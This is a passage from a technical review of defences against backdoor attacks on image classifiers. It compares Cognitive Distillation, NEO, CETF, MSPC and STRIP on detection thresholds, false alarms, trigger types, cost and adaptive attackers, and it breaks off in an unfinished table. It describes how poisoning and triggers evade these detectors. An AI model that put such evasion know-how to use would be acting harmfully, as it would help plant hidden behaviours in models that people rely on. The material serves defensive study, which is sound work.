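Two numbers make this check more precise, the share of the picture that the mask keeps (the mask norm divided by the number of pixels) and the remaining mismatch. If the mask keeps nearly everything, α is too low. If it keeps almost nothing and the mismatch is large, α is too high, and the optimiser is shrinking the mask at the expense of reproducing the output. If it keeps almost nothing and the mismatch is small, α may be fine, and the network may be relying on a small part of the picture.

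The defender should look at a few dozen clean images instead of one or two, since even a clean image can have a small sufficient region. Averaging the remaining mismatch over several random colours also helps, because a single colour may resemble part of the object.

Small steps in α are safer than large ones. *BAN* (2024), a backdoor detector that masks the network's internal features instead of the pixels, uses a similar check to choose the weight of its own penalty. With weights from 0 to 0.6, the mask's norm stayed above 8,000 out of a possible 8,192. It was 7,898 at 0.7, 597 at 0.8, and 22 at 0.9. Almost all of the drop came between 0.7 and 0.9, so a defender who tried only 0.5 and 1 could have missed the useful values. Input masks may change less abruptly, given the tenfold range on CIFAR-10, but that range is an average over networks, and a single network's could be narrower.

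## Turning a mask or a region into a verdict

NEO and CETF each end with a transplant test, which gives a yes-or-no answer. Cognitive Distillation ends with a number, the mask norm, so the defender has to decide which values are suspicious. Huang and colleagues do this by comparing each image's norm with the norms of images known to be clean.

### Setting the threshold

The defender runs Cognitive Distillation on a small clean set and computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the mask norms. The threshold is

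t = μ − γσ,

and the defender flags every image whose norm is t or less. A larger γ lowers the threshold and so flags fewer images. Huang and colleagues used 1% of the clean training images and γ = 1. On CIFAR-10, 1% is about 500 images. If their norms had a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 60, the threshold would be 240, or a little under a quarter of the 1,024 pixels.

If the clean norms follow a normal distribution, γ = 1 flags 15.9% of clean images. The measured rates were close to that. CD-L's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 test images was between 11% and 17% for 10 of the 11 attacks.

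The exception was the FC attack, which spreads optimised noise over the image. For this attack, the rule flagged 33% to 37% of the clean test images on all five networks. In a normal distribution, that corresponds to a threshold only about 0.4 standard deviations below the mean. Huang and colleagues don't explain the high rate, but the clean test images in that experiment may have had smaller masks than the training images used to set the threshold. A deployed system could have the same problem. If a camera photographs road signs from further away than in the clean set, the signs cover fewer pixels, and the rule will flag more of them.

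A defender also can't tell from the clean set alone how many triggered images the rule will catch. With the BadNets patch, the rule caught every triggered test image on ResNet-18 but only 44% on PreActivationResNet-101, although its false positive rates on the two networks were nearly equal, at 14.5% and 14.7%.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose 10,000 images arrive and 100 of them carry a trigger. At γ = 1, the rule flags 15.9% of the 9,900 clean images, or about 1,570. If it also flags 95 of the triggered images, under 6% of the roughly 1,670 flagged images carry a trigger.

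Raising γ to 3 reduces the false alarms to about 13, because only 0.135% of a normal distribution lies more than three standard deviations below the mean. How many more triggered images it misses depends on how small their masks are. For the table below, I assume that both sets of norms are normally distributed, with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 60 for clean images, and a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 55 for triggered ones.

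| γ | Threshold | Clean images flagged | Triggered images caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 1,571 | 95 of 100 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 180 | 225 | 71 of 100 | 24% |
| 3 | 120 | 13 | 29 of 100 | 69% |

At γ = 3, most flagged images are triggered, but the rule misses 71 others. If the triggered norms had a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 20, the same rule would catch nearly all triggered images. The defender can't tell which case applies without measuring some triggered images.

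The false alarm count at γ = 3 is also less reliable than it looks. Under a normal distribution, fewer than one of the 500 clean images would fall below the threshold on average, so the defender can't check the rate on the clean set. If none does, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 59 false alarms instead of 13. The threshold can also be negative, for example −30 with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 110. The rule then flags nothing, because a mask norm can't be less than zero.

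A threshold set at a percentile of the clean norms doesn't require them to be normally distributed, and it can't be negative. Using the fifth-smallest of 500 clean norms as the threshold would flag about 1% of clean images whatever the shape of the distribution, provided that new images resemble the clean set. That would still produce 99 false alarms in the example.

AUROC does not reflect this problem, but Huang and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all detection rates. When 5% of the images are triggered, a detector that guesses at random scores about 5%. For the BadNets patch on German traffic signs, with a ResNet-18, CD-L had an AUROC of 97.35% on the training images but scored only 44.90% on this measure. Its average precision-recall score over all the training-set tests was 76.78%.

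### Why clean pictures can have small masks

The rule flags images whose masks are small compared with those of clean images, so it raises alarms even if the network has no backdoor. Some clean images have small masks because the object is small or far away, and others because a distinctive detail is enough to identify the class.

Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class would help with the second cause. On CIFAR-10, 500 clean images give about 50 per class, enough to estimate each threshold roughly. For the 200 ImageNet classes, 1% of the 100,000 training images is only five per class.

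A shortcut that the network learned from ordinary data, such as the link in CelebA between gender and blond hair or heavy makeup, is harder to allow for. When Huang and colleagues repeated the small-mask analysis for all 40 attributes, they found other strong links. Several match familiar stereotypes, such as the links between men and various kinds of beard, and between makeup and arched eyebrows.

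They also found negative scores for brown and black hair, which means that these colours were rarer among the faces with the smallest masks than in the whole dataset. They interpret this as evidence that gender is hard to predict for people with those hair colours. A simpler explanation is that a larger share of one hair colour leaves a smaller share for the others. If 90% of the selected faces were blond, few could have brown or black hair, regardless of how the network used those colours. A larger mask also doesn't mean that the prediction is less accurate.

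In a training set, the label can help distinguish a shortcut of this kind from an attack. If a stop sign with a yellow sticker is labeled "speed limit", a person checking the flagged image will notice that the label is wrong. The label "female" on an image of a blond woman is correct. This check fails for attacks such as SIG, which leave the labels correct.

At run time, there is no true label to compare with the prediction. Suppose the gender classifier labels a blond man as female because of his hair. A small part of the image has produced a wrong answer, just as a trigger would. Flagging this image would be a false alarm for a defender looking for attackers, but a useful warning for someone who wants to know when the classifier is unreliable. A system that rejected images with small masks would also wrongly reject blond women with heavy makeup more often than other people.

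### Adding a transplant test

A transplant test can check the flagged images without relying on mask size. It copies the pixels of each flagged image where the mask value is above some cut-off, and pastes them onto clean images from other classes.

This combination would find candidates with the mask norm, which takes little enough compute to keep γ at 1, and then remove false alarms with the transplant test. Huang and colleagues didn't test it, but NEO's results give a rough idea of how much the second stage could help. On faces, NEO's transplant test confirmed none of the clean candidates and all of the triggered ones. On traffic signs, it confirmed eight of 15 clean candidates and 38 of 40 triggered ones. The table applies these rates to the 1,571 false and 95 real alarms at γ = 1.

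| Second-stage rates | False alarms left | Real alarms left | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As on NEO's faces | 0 | 95 | 100% |
| As on NEO's traffic signs | 838 | 90 | 10% |

The range is wide partly because NEO's counts are small. NEO also chose its candidates by covering regions, so they may differ from images with small masks. A clean image with a small mask contains a compact region that is enough to produce its prediction, and pasting that region onto other images may produce the same prediction. For example, blond hair pasted onto a dark-haired face could well change the predicted gender.

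Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, found a similar effect in a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat. The network still classified it as a cat after they multiplied its pixel values until much of the picture turned white. They stamped the remaining pattern onto a black image, a noisy one and another photograph, and concluded that the network relied on a spurious feature. A transplant test can therefore confirm that a pattern controls the prediction, but not whether someone planted it.

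The second stage can also dismiss real attacks. If the attacker uses a different trigger for each image, the one from the flagged image may not work on any other. A defender could therefore lower an alarm's priority after a failed transplant rather than dismiss it.

### Cleaning a training set

A defender who still has the training data can run the same method on all of it, then remove the suspicious images or use them to repair the network. Huang and colleagues suggest flagging images whose norms are far below the mean or median of the whole dataset, so the defender doesn't need a separate clean set. But the triggered images then lower the threshold. With the norms in the earlier example, a dataset with 5% triggered images would have a mean of about 293 and a standard deviation of about 68, so the threshold at γ = 1 would fall from 240 to about 224.

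For repair, they use Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which trains the network further on two groups of images. It raises the loss on a suspicious group, so that the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class, and lowers the loss on a trusted group to preserve accuracy. ABL normally chooses the groups by training loss, because networks learn triggered images faster than clean ones. CD + ABL instead puts the 2.5% of images with the smallest mask norms in the suspicious group and the 70% with the largest in the trusted group. They train the network on both groups for five epochs and leave out the remaining 27.5% of images, where the norms are least informative.

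Huang and colleagues evaluate the two groups with a true rejection rate (TRR), which is the precision of the suspicious group, and a false acceptance rate (FAR), which is the share of the trusted group that is triggered. The usual definitions of both rates divide by the number of triggered images instead.

For example, suppose 2,500 of 50,000 training images are triggered. The suspicious group has 1,250 images, 1,200 of them triggered, and the trusted group has 35,000 images, 35 of them triggered.

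| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| TRR as the paper defines it | 1,200 / 1,250 | 96% |
| Share of triggered images in the suspicious group | 1,200 / 2,500 | 48% |
| FAR as the paper defines it | 35 / 35,000 | 0.1% |
| Share of triggered images in the trusted group | 35 / 2,500 | 1.4% |

The last row is what most people would call a false acceptance rate. Huang and colleagues report it separately under the name "recall".

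On CIFAR-10, averaged over 11 attacks and five networks, CD-L had the highest TRR and the lowest FAR of the methods compared. After unlearning, it also had the lowest attack success rate, followed by CD-F. This is good evidence that better selection improves ABL, though some attacks may have survived despite the low average.

ABL's fixed 2.5% worked in an experiment where 5% of the images were triggered. If only 1% (500 images) had been triggered, at least 750 of the 1,250 images in the suspicious group would have been clean, and ABL would have trained the network to forget their correct labels. Clean-label attacks such as SIG cause a related problem even with perfect selection, because the triggered images are correctly labeled as the target class. Raising the loss on them could reduce accuracy on that class, and training on the trusted group would have to make up for it.

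Removing the suspicious images and retraining from scratch is simpler, but the FAR then becomes the poisoning rate of the new training set. Even a FAR of 0.1% may be too high, because the blended attack on a face recogniser described earlier could succeed with a poisoning rate of about 0.02%.

### One mask for the whole training set

Pal and colleagues developed a method for finding triggered training images that needs neither a clean set nor a threshold chosen by the defender. They give the example of videos that parents record at home to help diagnose autism, where nobody can guarantee a clean set because nobody can supervise the recordings.

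Their method builds on scaled prediction consistency (SPC), which multiplies an image's pixel values by each whole number from 2 to 12 and counts how often the network's prediction stays the same. A triggered image should usually keep its prediction because the trigger dominates it. But pixel values are capped at white, so a bright trigger can disappear at high scales. A clean image can also keep its prediction if its object is dark enough to remain visible.

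Mask-aware SPC (MSPC) subtracts a small constant τ from the image, which helps to keep the trigger from turning white, then multiplies the result by a mask m and by each scale. Each scale counts as +1 if the image keeps its original class and −1 if the class changes, and the image's score is the average. If the mask keeps the trigger and removes the rest, a triggered image should score near +1, while a clean image loses its object and should score below 0. MSPC flags every image with a score above 0, which amounts to a majority vote. With 11 scales, an image that keeps its class at six of them scores (6 − 5)/11 = 0.09 and is flagged.

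MSPC learns one mask for the whole dataset rather than one for each input, but it scores each image separately. It starts with a mask that keeps every pixel and alternates between two steps. It first scores all the training images with the current mask and marks those that score above 0 as triggered. It then adjusts the mask by gradient descent so that the marked images, taken together, give similar outputs before and after masking and scaling, with a penalty on the mask's size.

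A shared mask suits a trigger that always appears in the same place. It would probably work poorly for a sticker that moves from image to image, because the mask would have to keep every possible position. MSPC also needs a collection of triggered images to learn from, so a defender couldn't start with a single suspicious image at run time.

Pal and colleagues tested MSPC with ResNet-18 networks and 10% triggered images. They then removed the flagged images and retrained.

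| Dataset and attack | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100% | 15.6% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 87.9% | 11.3% | 32.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, blended | 97.9% | 0.6% | 32.4% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, BadNets | 100% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, blended | 93.5% | 0.3% | 89.3% |

On ImageNet, MSPC missed 6.5% of the blended images. The missed images made up about 0.7% of the remaining training data, yet the retrained network still had a working backdoor. The WaNet figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 46.6 points, which is consistent with the attack failing completely in two runs and succeeding about 99% of the time in the third. A defender who cleans a dataset once should therefore not rely on the average.

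The automatic threshold doesn't remove the false alarm problem either. On CIFAR-10, MSPC flagged 10% to 16% of clean images, about as many as Cognitive Distillation does at γ = 1, and accuracy fell by six to nine points after retraining. When an attack poisoned only 0.3% of the images, MSPC caught 90.4% of the poisoned images and flagged 12% of the clean ones. In a dataset of 50,000, that means flagging about 136 poisoned images and 6,000 clean ones.

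*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) presents a defence that also needs no clean data. It trains a network on the suspect dataset, identifies the poisoned classes, extracts the critical part of the trigger, and then looks for the triggered images. Cognitive Distillation works in the opposite order, extracting a pattern from each image before it is known whether any class is poisoned. Aseervatham and colleagues argue that their order makes the result easier to explain, because the defender can see the harmful part of the trigger. But a method that begins with whole classes needs a dataset, so, like MSPC, it can help a defender who has the training data but not one who has only the trained network and an incoming image.

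## Triggers that are not patches

Triggers that blend in a cartoon, add a sine wave or warp the image change nearly every pixel, so no small region contains the whole trigger. NEO, CETF and TRIM test one region at a time and have trouble with such images. Cognitive Distillation can keep any set of pixels, each to any degree, and it compares best with other detectors on full-image triggers. It can flag these images, but its masks are much less useful for locating the trigger.

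### Region searches on a full-image trigger

Udeshi and colleagues compare NEO with six other defences and name one weakness for each. NEO's weakness is distributed triggers, because it defines a trigger as something that fits inside a small square.

Suppose an attacker blends a faint cartoon over an entire 32 × 32 picture of a cat, and the network labels the result as a plane. An 8 × 8 blocker hides 64 of the 1,024 pixels, so 94% of the cartoon stays visible at any position. The network will probably output "plane" at all 400 positions. In that case, NEO has no candidates to test and returns "plane" without flagging the image. A blocker that hid half of the cartoon would also hide half of the cat, so a change in the network's answer could come from losing either one.

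The transplant test would probably fail as well. Even if the blocker changed the class, the copied square would contain only 6% of the cartoon and would be unlikely to change the class of other pictures.

This is consistent with NEO detecting 86% of the CIFAR-10 pictures with half-transparent triggers, because the blocker could still cover those triggers.

CETF can use larger rectangles, but its area penalty limits them to about 28% of a 160 × 160 picture, so they contain at most about 28% of a full-image pattern. The penalty is weaker for 32 × 32 pictures, where even a rectangle around the whole picture can score well. That doesn't help detect a trigger, because pasting one whole picture over another always transfers its class, so a clean picture scores just as well.

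TRIM's pieces can have any shape, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say it handles blended triggers. But TRIM excludes large pieces and fills in the others one at a time, so most of a full-image pattern stays visible in every test. If no single piece changes the prediction, TRIM repaints nothing. Its success against a blended trigger would make more sense if the backdoor needed nearly all of the pattern, or if one part of the picture contained most of it.

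A search can also look for triggers that are not regions. *DeBackdoor* (2025) checks a whole network instead of one picture, and it defines a separate search space for each type of attack. For a patch, it searches over location, size and pattern. For a warp, it searches over the starting values of the field that shifts the pixels.

The defender has to decide in advance which types of trigger to try, but the search space doesn't have to match the attack exactly. The LIRA attack generates different noise for each picture, yet a search for one fixed noise pattern still detected it well. NEO, CETF and TRIM don't offer a choice of trigger type, since they all describe a trigger by its location.

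### Masks for full-image triggers

Huang and colleagues examined Cognitive Distillation's masks for 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and poisoning 5% of the training images for each attack. Three of the attacks use small patches or scattered pixels, and their masks highlighted the main part of the trigger. The other eight change the whole image, and their masks were faint, scattered and mostly away from the main object.

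They concluded that the network uses only a small part of a trigger, even when the trigger covers the entire image. They proposed that this happens because the link between a trigger and the target class is simpler than the link between a real object and its class, so the network learns the easiest clue in the trigger and ignores the rest.

To test this, they simplified the triggers and repeated the attacks:

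1. Take a triggered training image and its mask.
2. Mark every pixel whose mask value is above 0.05.
3. Keep the marked pixels of the triggered image, and restore the clean image's pixels everywhere else.
4. Train a network on the simplified images, then test it on images with the original, complete trigger.

This reduced the eight full-image triggers to about 40% of the image. The attack success rate stayed close to the original for every attack and rose slightly for FC, SIG and WaNet.

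The experiment shows that 40% of the pixels is enough to teach a network the backdoor, but not that 40% is enough to activate it, because the test images contained the complete trigger. The network may also have learned more than 40% of each pattern, because every image has its own mask and two images can keep different parts of the same cartoon. If each mask kept a random 40%, ten images together would show more than 99% of the cartoon.

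The experiment also doesn't compare the masks with other ways of removing 60% of a trigger. SIG's sine wave repeats six times across the picture, so a random 40% of it might work just as well. Training one network on a random 40% of the trigger's pixels and another on the 60% that the mask dropped would help test this. If either attack worked as well as the original, this would show that full-image triggers are repetitive, but not that the masks had found the important part.

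### A small norm is not a location

Forty per cent of a 32 × 32 picture is about 410 pixels, more than many objects occupy. The mask norm can still be small because it adds up the mask values instead of counting pixels. Suppose the mask for a clean picture has a value of 0.9 at 300 object pixels, the mask for a triggered picture has a value of 0.15 at 410 scattered pixels, and all other values are zero. The norms are then 270 and 61.5, so a defender who flags small norms catches the triggered picture even though its mask includes more pixels.

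The 40% figure therefore constrains the norm only loosely. If 410 pixels are above 0.05 and the other 614 are at or below it, the norm could be anywhere from about 20 to 441. Cognitive Distillation's low norms come from faint masks as well as sparse ones.

To cover the trigger, the defender has to choose a cut-off for the mask. In the example, a cut-off of 0.5 selects no pixels, while 0.05 selects 410. Covering those 410 pixels removes 40% of the picture, probably including parts of the object. If the prediction then changes, the defender can't tell whether it changed because the trigger is missing or because the picture is damaged. If it doesn't change, the remaining 60% of the trigger may still be working.

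Pasting the 410 pixels onto clean pictures has a similar problem. The search showed that the network gives nearly the same output when each pixel is a mix of 15% its own colour and 85% a random colour. A transplant test that copies the pixels at full strength would also copy recognisable parts of the original object.

A faint, scattered mask is still useful because it means the trigger probably isn't a patch. The defender can then choose a repair that doesn't need the trigger's outline, such as unlearning with Anti-Backdoor Learning, which uses the whole of each flagged image.

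### Detection by trigger family

Huang and colleagues tested detection of 12 attacks on three datasets and six network architectures, with triggers added to 5% of the images. CD-L's average AUROC was 94.90% on test images, slightly below its 96.45% on training images. They compared CD-L with five other methods, including STRIP and Frequency. Without running the suspect network, Frequency uses a discrete cosine transform to measure how much fine and coarse variation an image contains, and a trained classifier then looks for unusual values.

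Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where they tested 11 attacks on five networks each. Four of these attacks need a short description:

- CL (clean-label) adds a patch to images that the attacker has also altered with adversarial noise, and leaves their labels correct.
- FC, which adds optimised noise, also leaves the labels correct.
- DFST uses a generative network to change the style of each picture.
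- Smooth changes the whole picture while avoiding the unusual frequencies that many triggers leave behind.

The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five networks.

| Trigger family | Attack | CD-L, training | CD-L, test | STRIP, test | Frequency, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or a few pixels | BadNets | 94.03% | 94.72% | 97.66% | 91.59% |
| Patch or a few pixels | Trojan | 96.91% | 96.72% | 92.14% | 93.36% |
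| Patch or a few pixels | Input-Aware | 97.97% | 97.85% | 89.75% | 97.58% |
| Patch with noise | CL | 98.75% | 85.31% | 96.04% | 91.59% |
| Optimised noise | FC | 99.17% | 98.22% | 76.97% | 98.11% |
| Overlay | Blended cartoon | 93.47% | 93.44% | 83.02% | 79.40% |
| Overlay | SIG | 96.91% | 90.90% | 57.44% | 56.46% |
| Warp | WaNet | 95.69% | 96.08% | 84.64% | 96.65% |
| Change of style | Nashville | 98.10% | 97.34% | 48.30% | 67.71% |
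| Change of style | DFST | 88.96% | 89.80% | 58.51% | 87.34% |
| Change of style | Smooth | 91.09% | 89.03% | 55.81% | 47.84% |

CD-L's advantage over STRIP and Frequency is small for local triggers and large for the rest. On test images, CD-L averages 96.4% for BadNets, Trojan and Input-Aware, compared with 93.2% for STRIP and 94.2% for Frequency. For the other eight attacks, CD-L averages 92.5%, compared with 70.1% for STRIP and 78.1% for Frequency.

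The published averages slightly exaggerate CD-L's lead over Frequency. Huang and colleagues report 96.45% for CD-L and 84.62% for Frequency on training images, but Frequency's average leaves out the German traffic signs and ImageNet. They had trained the Frequency detector on the traffic signs and would have had to retrain it for ImageNet's larger images. CD-L's average includes both datasets, and it did very well on them. On the 11 CIFAR-10 attacks that both methods faced, CD-L averages 95.55% on training images and 93.58% on test images, while Frequency averages 84.62% and 82.51%.

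STRIP did better than CD-L on the CIFAR-10 BadNets patch, scoring 97.66% on test images against 94.72%. The difference is due to PreActivationResNet-101, where CD-L scored only 77.63% and STRIP scored 98.54%. On the other four networks, CD-L averaged 99.0% and STRIP averaged 97.4%. But a defender may not have one of those four, and STRIP's results for this trigger varied much less between networks.

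STRIP performed close to chance on all three attacks that change an image's style. Huang and colleagues conclude that stylised triggers can defeat STRIP's blending test. This is likely because blending a picture with a clean one dilutes its style, so the prediction changes as it does for a clean picture. A bright patch stays recognisable after blending.

Frequency did no better than chance on Smooth, as expected for an attack that hides its frequency traces. It did slightly better than CD-L on WaNet. Its test scores for CL and BadNets are identical to two decimal places, although its training scores for them differ by more than six points, so one of the test scores may be a copying error.

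### Where Cognitive Distillation does worst

DFST was the hardest attack for CD-L on training images and the third hardest on test images. The scores ranged from 97.22% on ResNet-18 to 80.81% on PreActivationResNet-101. The 80.81% overstates how well detection worked on that network, where the area under the precision-recall curve was only 13.49%, against about 5% for random guessing.

A change of style isn't always hard to detect, as CD-L scored 97.34% on Instagram's Nashville filter. Perhaps any small part of a filtered picture shows the same change of colour, so a few pixels are enough to identify the filter. DFST generates its change separately for each picture, and the network may need to see more of the picture to recognise it.

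For CL, CD-L's score fell from 98.75% on training images to 85.31% on test images. Part of the fall comes from triggered test images that didn't fool the network. On GoogLeNet, the attack succeeded only 53.6% of the time, and when a trigger fails, the mask need not be small. If CD-L had ranked every successful attack above every clean image and been unable to tell the failed ones from clean images, its AUROC would have been 0.536 + 0.464 × 0.5 = 77%. It scored 65.27%, so there must be another cause.

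The clean labels may be the cause. In the training set, CL's triggered pictures already show the target class. At test time, the triggered pictures show other classes, and the network may still give the true class a high score. To reproduce that output, the mask has to keep the object, as in the earlier example of a cat that the network labels as a plane. SIG also uses clean labels, and its score fell by six points. FC uses them too, but its score fell by less than one point, so clean labels can't be the whole explanation.

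The choice of network matters about as much as the choice of attack. These are CD-L's averages on training images over the 11 CIFAR-10 attacks:

| Network | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.6% |
| VGG-16 | 95.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 95.8% |
| PreActivationResNet-101 | 90.3% |

The example masks and the simplified-trigger experiment both come from ResNet-18, where the method works best. Masks from the other networks could be less clear, particularly for full-image triggers. For example, CD-L scored 99.92% on ResNet-18 and 73.66% on GoogLeNet with the blended cartoon trigger.

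Only one attack with a full-image trigger, ISSBA, was tested on larger photographs. It uses an encoder network to add a different, invisible pattern to each picture. On the 200 ImageNet classes, CD-L scored 99.99% on test pictures with this attack, while STRIP scored 68.73%. With a BadNets patch, CD-L scored 100% on ImageNet pictures and 99.14% on German traffic signs. The ISSBA figure comes from only two networks, which classified 57% and 62% of clean pictures correctly. It doesn't show how CD-L would do on large photographs with a blended pattern, a warp or a change of style.

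### Poisoning rates

An attacker can also choose how many training images to poison. Huang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10% of the images poisoned. Even at 1%, most attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time. Cognitive Distillation performed well at every rate, but did slightly worse on the blended cartoon, DFST, Smooth and WaNet attacks at rates above 5%.

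More poisoned images make these four attacks harder to detect. AUROC compares pairs of clean and triggered images, so it doesn't depend directly on how many of each there are, and the mask norms themselves must have changed. All four attacks use full-image triggers. One possible reason for the change is that a network that sees more poisoned examples learns more of the pattern, which would make the smallest sufficient mask larger. If so, the simplified-trigger result also depends on the poisoning rate, but the experiment used only 5%.

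Several other methods were more sensitive to the poisoning rate, including the detection step of Anti-Backdoor Learning. Activation clustering and Spectral Signatures look for unusual groups or directions in the network's internal features, and with few triggered images there may be no clear group. The Frequency detector was fairly stable, as expected, because it examines only the image.

The range from 1% to 10% leaves out the lower poisoning rates that some attackers can use. The blended attack on a face recogniser described earlier needed a rate of only about 0.02%, which would be ten training images on CIFAR-10.

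### Attackers who know about the method

Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who know that the defender uses mask norms. They report that even partial evasion requires such an attacker to give up either stealth or attack success. Two of the tests, described earlier under Cognitive Distillation, used a larger patch and a modified training objective. The others changed the strength of the attack.

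A more visible blended cartoon lowered the AUROC, but it also made the triggered pictures easy for a person to spot. Weakening the attack lowered the AUROC too. When the attacker poisoned fewer images, Cognitive Distillation lost less AUROC than the other detectors. It was less robust when the cartoon was extremely faint, but the attack barely worked then. Both Cognitive Distillation and STRIP depend on how the network responds to the trigger, so neither has much to detect when the response is weak.

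The Nashville attack succeeded only 15.6% of the time with the changed training objective. Cognitive Distillation could detect images triggered by FC, SIG and WaNet even when the attack success rate was low.

Whether these drawbacks would stop an attacker depends on the situation. Visibility matters when someone looks at the pictures, as a person cleaning a dataset might, but less at an automatic gate that nobody monitors image by image. A low success rate matters less to an attacker who can try several times. If each attempt succeeds 15.6% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of five succeeds 57% of the time, though the defender also has five chances to notice.

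All of these tests also used ResNet-18, the network on which the ordinary attacks were easiest to detect. On a network like PreActivationResNet-101, where CD-L's AUROC is only 74% even for the plain BadNets patch, an attacker might not have to give up anything to avoid detection.

### Attackers outside the tests

The versions of Input-Aware and WaNet in the table differ from the originals because the attacker in most of these tests can only poison the training data. Huang and colleagues used the two attacks' triggers but not their special training. They also had to strengthen WaNet's warp, because the original settings didn't produce an effective backdoor under ordinary training. The results for these two attacks might therefore not apply to the versions that an attacker with control over training would use.

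They also trained their networks without data augmentation, which randomly changes the training pictures, for example by shifting or flipping them. Augmentation can weaken an attack, so leaving it out favored the attacker. But most networks in use are trained with augmentation, and its effect on the size of the masks is unknown.

Abbasi and colleagues describe several kinds of attack that are not among the 12. One uses a natural feature, such as a pair of glasses, as the trigger. Cognitive Distillation might produce small masks for these, as it did for blond hair in the CelebA experiment. However, clean pictures can contain glasses too, so a defender would struggle to tell the attack from an ordinary shortcut. Another kind uses real objects instead of changing image files directly, as all 12 attacks do. The effect of these objects depends on their position, the viewing angle and the image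 quality.

Other attackers modify the network after training. They can edit the weights of a network that others download, or poison a pretrained network that others build on. Abbasi and colleagues also describe hardware attacks in which changing a single bit in memory activates a backdoor in a network already in use. Cognitive Distillation could still run on the altered network, but a defender who had measured the clean mask norms earlier would be using a threshold set on the original network. Rerunning the clean pictures from time to time would reveal any change in their norms.

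An all-to-all attack challenges the method's basic assumption. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy define it as an attack that sends each class to its own wrong class. For example, a sticker might turn stop signs into speed-limit signs and speed-limit signs into warning signs. The sticker alone doesn't decide the prediction, because the network also has to recognise the sign underneath. The smallest sufficient mask would have to keep both, so it should be at least as large as a clean picture's mask. The experiments don't include an attack of this type. A source-specific backdoor could cause the same problem, because the network's response to the trigger also depends on the object's class.

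If the trigger is a patch, a deletion test should still work here, because covering the patch returns the network to the correct class, whichever class that is. NEO's transplant test should also work, because it pastes the patch onto pictures of that one class, and the backdoor sends them all to the same wrong class. CETF would probably dismiss the patch for the same reason it would probably miss a source-specific backdoor.

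## Cost, access and accuracy beside saliency-based detection

A saliency heat map takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. But SentiNet must also test the region it finds, and that test takes nearly as much computation as some of the searches.

### Counting passes

A forward pass runs the network once on one image. A backward pass computes gradients and takes about as much compute as two forward passes during training, so the counts below are all in forward-pass equivalents.

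Cognitive Distillation runs the network once on the original image and then takes 100 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, the total computation is equivalent to 1 + 100 × (1 + 2) = 301 forward passes. The method doesn't change the network's weights, so the software can skip their gradients, which are about half the work of a backward pass. This would reduce the total to about 201.

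NEO's full search takes one pass on the original image and 400 on the covered copies. Each position that changes the class then needs a transplant test on k clean images. With k = 100 and three such positions, the total is 401 + 300 = 701 passes. Once NEO has stored a position, a later image needs only two passes, plus k if its class changes.

CETF scores 40 rectangles at the start and up to 40 new ones in each of at most 100 generations. Each score takes one pass for the covered image and ten for the clean images that receive the rectangle. A search therefore takes at most 40 × 101 × 11 = 44,440 passes if the software stores old scores instead of recomputing them. It can stop early only after the best score has stayed the same for ten generations, so even the shortest search takes about 40 × 11 × 11 = 4,840 passes.

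SentiNet needs a few passes through the model to compute its heat maps. It then pastes each candidate region, and a noise-filled copy of it, onto n clean images, which takes another 2n passes per region.

The table assumes 100 clean images for each transplant test in NEO and SentiNet, and a network that classifies 1,000 images a second.

| Method | Forward passes per image | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 0.001 s |
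| NEO, position stored | 2, plus 100 if the class changes | 0.002 s or 0.1 s |
| SentiNet | about 200 per region | 0.2 s per region |
| Cognitive Distillation | 201 to 301 | 0.2 to 0.3 s |
| NEO, full search | 401, plus 100 per candidate | 0.4 s or more |
| CETF | 4,840 to 44,440 | 5 to 44 s |

With two candidate regions, SentiNet takes more computation than Cognitive Distillation. Using ten clean images, as in CETF, would greatly reduce that computation but make SentiNet's detection less reliable.

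These times assume that the graphics card can process many images together. NEO's 400 covered copies don't depend on each other, so they can all run in one batch, and so can SentiNet's pasted images. Cognitive Distillation's steps must run in order because each mask depends on the previous one. If one step on a single image took 10 ms, the verdict would take a second, even though the card could process many other images at the same time. CETF's generations also run in order, but each runs a batch of 440 images.

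Using 20 rectangles instead of 40 lowers CETF's maximum to 22,220 passes. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, between 0.7% and 3.2% of attacks got through with 20 rectangles, compared with at most 0.72% with 40. Some defenders may accept that to halve the computation, but even half of 44 seconds is too long for most live systems.

For cleaning a training set, it is more useful to compare the computation with that needed for training. Cognitive Distillation runs 100 steps on every image, which takes about as much computation as 100 epochs of training, or somewhat less if the software skips the gradients for the weights. Huang and colleagues trained their networks for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, 40 on German traffic signs and 200 on ImageNet. Checking the whole training set would therefore take up to 1.7 times as much computation as training on CIFAR-10, up to 2.5 times as much on the traffic signs,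 and about half as much on ImageNet. A defender with enough computing power to train a network can usually check its data once as well.

Setting a threshold takes little compute by comparison. Cognitive Distillation uses about 150,000 passes on 500 clean images, which takes about two and a half minutes at 1,000 images a second. NEO's procedure for choosing Λ_T pastes each of ten crops onto 1,000 images, which takes ten seconds at the same rate.

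### Published run times

Udeshi and colleagues report that NEO can take as little as 4.4 ms per image. They timed it on a machine with eight Intel Broadwell processors and an NVIDIA Tesla P4 graphics card. Each test used a stream of 500 images, 50 of them triggered. The position of the first triggered image varied between tests. The table gives the total time and, in brackets, the average per image.

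| Network | First trigger 10% of the way in | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
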